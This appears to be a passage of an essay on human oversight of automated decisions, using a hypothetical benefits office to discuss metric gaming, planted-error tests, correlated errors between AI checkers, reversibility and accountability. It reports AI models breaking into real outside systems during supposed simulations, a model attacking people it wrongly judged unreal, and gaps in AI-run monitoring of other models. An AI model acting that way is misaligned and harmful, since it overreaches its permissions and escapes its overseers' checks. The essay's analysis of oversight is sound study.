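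A score for catching planted errors is much harder for reviewers to fake. A reviewer who doesn't know which claims are tests has to look for errors in all of them, which is what the office wants. She could still raise her score by objecting to more recommendations or by learning to recognise the tests.

Managers can cheat more easily, because whoever writes the planted errors controls how hard they are to catch. If reviewers catch 20% of realistic errors and 90% of obvious ones, a manager who makes half of the tests obvious can report a detection rate of 55% without any change in reviewing. Managers may also avoid reporting results that are too good. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed their production plans only slightly, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. A manager whose team catches 80% of planted errors has the same reason to report 70%.

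Comprehension tests vary more in how easily they can be gamed. A fixed list of questions is easy to game. In an experiment around 1970, the school district in Texarkana, in the United States, paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, but lost that value once the scores became the goal.

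As with comprehension audits, unpredictable follow-up questions make an oral examination much harder to fake. But a manager who chooses which reviewers take the examination could send only her best reviewers.

### Which safeguards have worked

There is good evidence for independent measurement. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised trial in which they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. The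 benefits office could copy the whole arrangement by having an outside body write the planted errors, with a budget that the office doesn't control.

Independent checks also exposed the gaming in Texarkana and in the English ambulance service, but exposing it is not enough to stop it. In 2003, inspectors identified Wiltshire's ambulance trust as one of the worst offenders, and auditors later found that its control room had altered the response times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look too closely at figures that showed its policy succeeding.

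Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. Suppose the benefits office tests its reviewers during one announced week in every 13, and they catch 60% of errors that week and 20% in the others. The office would report 60%, although the average is 23%. Unannounced tests at random times over the quarter would give a figure close to that average. The hospitals that cancelled operations during the measurement period show that institutions do prepare in this way. When England's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors in 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting in three. Spot checks can therefore find manipulation, but the commission did not test whether random checks prevent it.

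The evidence for using several measures is weaker. The star ratings combined about 50 indicators, but ambulance trusts still concentrated on the few that could cost them their stars. Having many measures therefore gives little protection if only two or three have consequences. It should help more to pair each measure with another that gets worse or stays the same when the first is gamed. Bevan and Hamblin suggest pairing ambulance response times with the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If response times improved and this share didn't, someone should ask why. For the benefits office, the obvious pair is the detection rate and the number of false overrides.

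Removing penalties is the hardest response to assess, because it may remove the motive to improve along with the motive to cheat. Scotland published hospital outcomes in a form designed not to damage reputations, and hospital staff rarely used them. In an experiment in Wisconsin, Hibbard and colleagues compared hospitals whose quality scores they publicised with hospitals that received their scores privately or not at all. The hospitals with publicised scores made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers cared about their hospitals' reputations, though they didn't expect to lose patients.

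A compromise is to hold the institution responsible rather than individual reviewers, much as a comprehension audit could stop a release but couldn't lead to disciplinary action. This should make reviewers more willing to admit what they don't know. Managers would still be under pressure and could pass it down to their staff, as seems to have happened in the ambulance trusts. None of these studies compared gaming with and without individual penalties, so the case for sparing individuals rests on fairness and common sense.

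Finally, an institution can use a measure to start inquiries rather than to distribute rewards. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which can be read directly, and "tin openers", which only indicate where to look. Override rates and review times are tin openers. If overrides fall suddenly, someone should read 50 claims and talk to the reviewers. Mid Staffordshire is an encouraging example of a measure leading to an inquiry, although the inquiry came too late for many patients. Visits can also uncover things that are not in the figures. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from a member of staff on nearly every visit.

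Even this approach works less well if people know what will trigger an inquiry. The English doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood expect he would have kept his patients' deaths below any published threshold. An office that finds a promising warning sign in its old logs should expect it to become less reliable once managers know about it.

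The benefits office can estimate how much gaming occurs by keeping a second measure that nobody has a reason to manipulate. An outside body could plant errors without telling the managers and report the results only to the board, which would agree not to use them in anyone's appraisal. If reviewers catch 60% of the office's planted errors but only 40% of equally difficult ones planted by the outside body, the official tests have probably become too easy or too familiar. Detecting a gap of that size again requires about 97 errors of each kind, so the outside tests, spread over a year, would add only about eight claims a month.

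## Does it matter who decides if the results are good?

In year four, the benefits office let its AI decide 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims alone, and the office made 237 mistakes a month, down from 256 in year one. Someone might still object because she fears this will lead to worse decisions later. She might also think that a person should decide whether to refuse someone a benefit, however accurate the AI is. People often make both objections at once, but the second doesn't depend on the first. If the office knew that its AI would never get worse and that it would never have to stop using it, she would no longer fear worse decisions, but she would still think a person should decide.

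### Keeping the option to withdraw the AI

Human authority can protect future results by keeping a change reversible. Suppose the AI develops a fault once every ten years that adds 1,000 wrong decisions a month. If the staff can still decide claims by hand, the office can switch the AI off after one month. If they need six months of retraining first, the fault adds another 6,000 wrong decisions, or 50 a month averaged over ten years.

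The year-four arrangement results in only 19 fewer mistakes a month than the year-one arrangement. If it also destroys the staff's ability to work without the AI, it makes results worse in the long run, unless such faults occur less than about once in 26 years. This estimate ignores the mistakes and delays of manual work, which would make the lost skill less valuable. A few good years would not rule out such faults, but a shutdown rehearsal would show the office roughly how long it would take to recover.

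Switching off the AI may not undo the damage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when AI introduces a flaw into AI research, the flaw can end up in a newly trained model, where it may be hard to detect and expensive to remove. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and says colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". A company in that position could still turn its models off but might not know which past results to trust.

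Some kinds of dependence are not a problem. Hospitals depend on electricity, and they prepare for power cuts by keeping generators rather than by training surgeons to operate without it. Similarly, the benefits office could keep a second AI system from another supplier as a backup. This would protect the office only if the second system did not have the same fault as the first.

### When two AI systems make the same mistake

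An AI that checks another AI's work may share its errors. Suppose the office considers replacing its reviewers with an AI checker. The AI makes 400 errors a month. The reviewers catch 60% of them, and the checker would normally catch 90%. But both AI systems might misread the benefit rules in the same way, causing half of the errors. The checker would then catch none of those 200 errors and 90% of the others, or 45% overall.

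| Errors missed, out of 400 | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker alone | 40 | 220 |
| Reviewers alone | 160 | 160 |
| Both, if reviewers catch 60% of what the checker misses | 16 | 88 |

The checker does better than the reviewers until the two AI systems share a third of the errors. The office might not notice when the overlap gets that large. If staff wrote the planted errors themselves, perhaps none would involve the misreading, and the checker would still score 90% on the test. As when testing reviewers, the office should include mistakes found on appeal or by specialists.

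Some AI companies already rely on a model to check its own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who says the staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another copy's output.

Using a different company's model as the checker may not solve the problem, because the two models may share errors. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a harmful code change from an AI model had to get past a human maintainer, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked people after concluding, without good reason, that they were not real, and the researchers found similar results in models from other providers. The study did not test how well models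 check one another, so it is only indirect evidence that AI checkers share errors.

Reviewers are not automatically independent either. If they see the checker's verdict first, they might abandon correct answers, as the doctors in the heart-sound trial did, and so catch far fewer than 60% of the errors the checker missed.

### Why machine checks may improve faster

People who favour automation can reply that an institution can test, change and improve a machine check much faster than it can do the same with a team of people. The benefits office could run its checker on 5,000 closed claims overnight, whereas one reviewer would need 200 working days to decide the same claims. It could then adjust the checker's instructions, rerun it on those claims and keep the better version. It could also add checkers built on different models and count how often they all miss the same error. An improvement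 would apply to every claim at once and would not be lost when an experienced reviewer retired. Anthropic's trial of permission prompts also suggests that some machine checks are already much better than tired people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how quickly a company can expand such a check. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three in July. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. By 9 September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude had reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours.

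The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing Claude models' behaviour, so it might have overlooked a kind of misconduct that it didn't recognise as wrong. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, so a different kind of check exposed the gap in the automated search.

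If the aim is to protect future results, the case for having a person approve every decision is fairly weak. There is a better case for keeping enough people who can independently decide a sample of cases, stop the system, and run a basic service without it.

### Legitimacy and the right to contest a decision

Even if the office solved all these problems and its AI stayed accurate forever, some people would still object to letting the AI decide who gets a benefit. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that public agencies owe their legitimacy partly to their expertise and their ability to respond to individual circumstances, whereas an algorithm applies rules fixed in advance. If a claimant missed a deadline because her child was in hospital, an official could take that into account. Even if he refused the claim, she might accept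 the refusal more readily because someone had considered her reasons.

But discretion can also be arbitrary. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm were using their discretion when they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. And a legislature could vote to automate a decision, which would give the system a democratic basis that one official's judgement lacks. The argument from legitimacy therefore seems much stronger for deciding whether someone had a good excuse than for checking whether someone's income is below a limit.

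The right to contest a decision matters in both cases, because even a simple rule can be applied to the wrong facts. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. According to Chatham House, the government would not reveal how SyRI used personal data, which made it extremely difficult for people to challenge their risk scores. A court found that the law behind the system breached the right to private life. Such secrecy would be objectionable even if the scores were accurate, because people can't defend themselves against a claim without being able to examine it.

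The MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights make a similar argument in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report to the UK Parliament published in September. They warn that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that this threatens their right to an effective remedy. The committee wants organisations to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people, and to explain fully what they use it for, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

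The committee also says that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a post by a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Together, these conditions are close to effective authority. They are only proposals so far, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

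Whether human involvement is meaningful already has legal consequences in the UK, which the data protection regulator explains for employers in ICO's *meaningful human involvement*. If a person is meaningfully involved in a hiring decision, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the employer must provide safeguards, including letting the applicant contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. An employer who treats a rubber stamp as meaningful involvement could therefore leave applicants with neither a real human decision nor the safeguards. EU guidance quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) says that organisations cannot escape the EU's rules by "fabricating human involvement". A regulator can enforce this only with evidence of what the reviewers do.

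### Blaming people for systems they don't control

Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision, correct it and answer for it. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a paper for London's borough councils, says a person must always be able to control an automated process, explain what happened and respond to residents. An institution can easily appoint someone to respond to complaints without giving that person any control over the process.

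*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure and failed to close, and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

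A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operators served as a "moral crumple zone": they took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation. She accepts that their actions made the accident worse. But they acted on misleading information from a control room that others had designed, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage led to the accident.

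Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but senior people had chosen to give them that system.

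Accountability is therefore a poor reason to keep a reviewer who has lost effective authority, because such a reviewer makes it easier for managers and suppliers to avoid responsibility. The committee similarly says that AI developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. An institution could look for this problem by listing everyone it has disciplined over an AI-assisted decision and checking whether each person had effective authority over the decision.

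### Green's alternative to human oversight rules

Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that human overseers usually can't provide the protection these policies rely on, but the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that the public would otherwise reject.

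One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the scores if they can't change a sentence, and that if they can, the court should have asked whether they were accurate and fair enough instead of relying on judges to correct them.

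He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, his answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm has proved and how much the decision calls for human discretion.

| | Algorithm not trustworthy | Algorithm trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | Mainly or only people decide | Mainly or only the algorithm decides |
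| Great need for discretion | Only people decide | Mainly or only people decide |

Where people and an algorithm would work together, the agency would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test it first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written case. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the oversight after adopting the algorithm.

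The benefits office's reviewers might have passed this test in year one, when they removed more errors than they added. They would have failed it in year two. The office would then have had to improve their work or argue publicly for doing without them. Under Green's scheme, the office would need good evidence about its oversight to keep permission to use the AI.

Most of the evidence from courts and hiring fits Green's view that people are usually bad at overriding algorithms, though the pricing managers at Zalando were an exception. These mixed results are a good reason to demand evidence for each use. One weakness of the scheme is that reviewers who are alert in a short experiment may not be alert a year later, so the continued monitoring is essential. Another is that a busy council could approve a technical report without understanding it, which would only move the rubber-stamping to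 a higher level.

### What each answer means for measurement

The disagreement about the value of human authority affects what counts as good oversight. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, the reviewers' work in year two was not meaningful, because they added as many errors as they removed. The committee's standard concerns how the reviewer reaches her view, so she could meet it by studying every claim and thinking for herself, even if she made as many mistakes as the AI. An institution that wants to know whether it meets both standards has to test for each one separately.

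If only results matter, a fall in human authority is good when reviewers cost more than the errors they prevent, but bad when it makes the AI harder to withdraw or leaves errors that no other check would catch. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about whole societies also counts here, since they expect institutions to treat people worse once they no longer need them.

If authority matters in itself, the institution should record the fall as a harm even when results improve, though it need not always prevent it. By year four, the benefits office had handed about 420 decisions a month to the AI for every mistake it avoided. People may disagree about whether that was a good exchange, but they can't judge it if the office reports only the 19 mistakes. Those who want a fixed limit could adopt a minimum level of human participation, as RAND's researchers suggest, and keep it even if the AI became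 more accurate than any reviewer.

The record must show who had real authority over each decision, not just who signed it. The office could report how often the AI's recommendation changes a reviewer's decision, and how many claimants had their case decided by someone with the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

It should also separate decisions by how much they matter to the person concerned. Suppose that, of the 8,000 claims the AI decides alone each month, it refuses 1,500 and pays the rest in full. A claimant who gets everything she asked for has little to contest. The office could send the 1,500 refusals back to its reviewers, who would then decide 3,500 claims a month instead of 2,000, still far fewer than the 10,000 they handled in year one.
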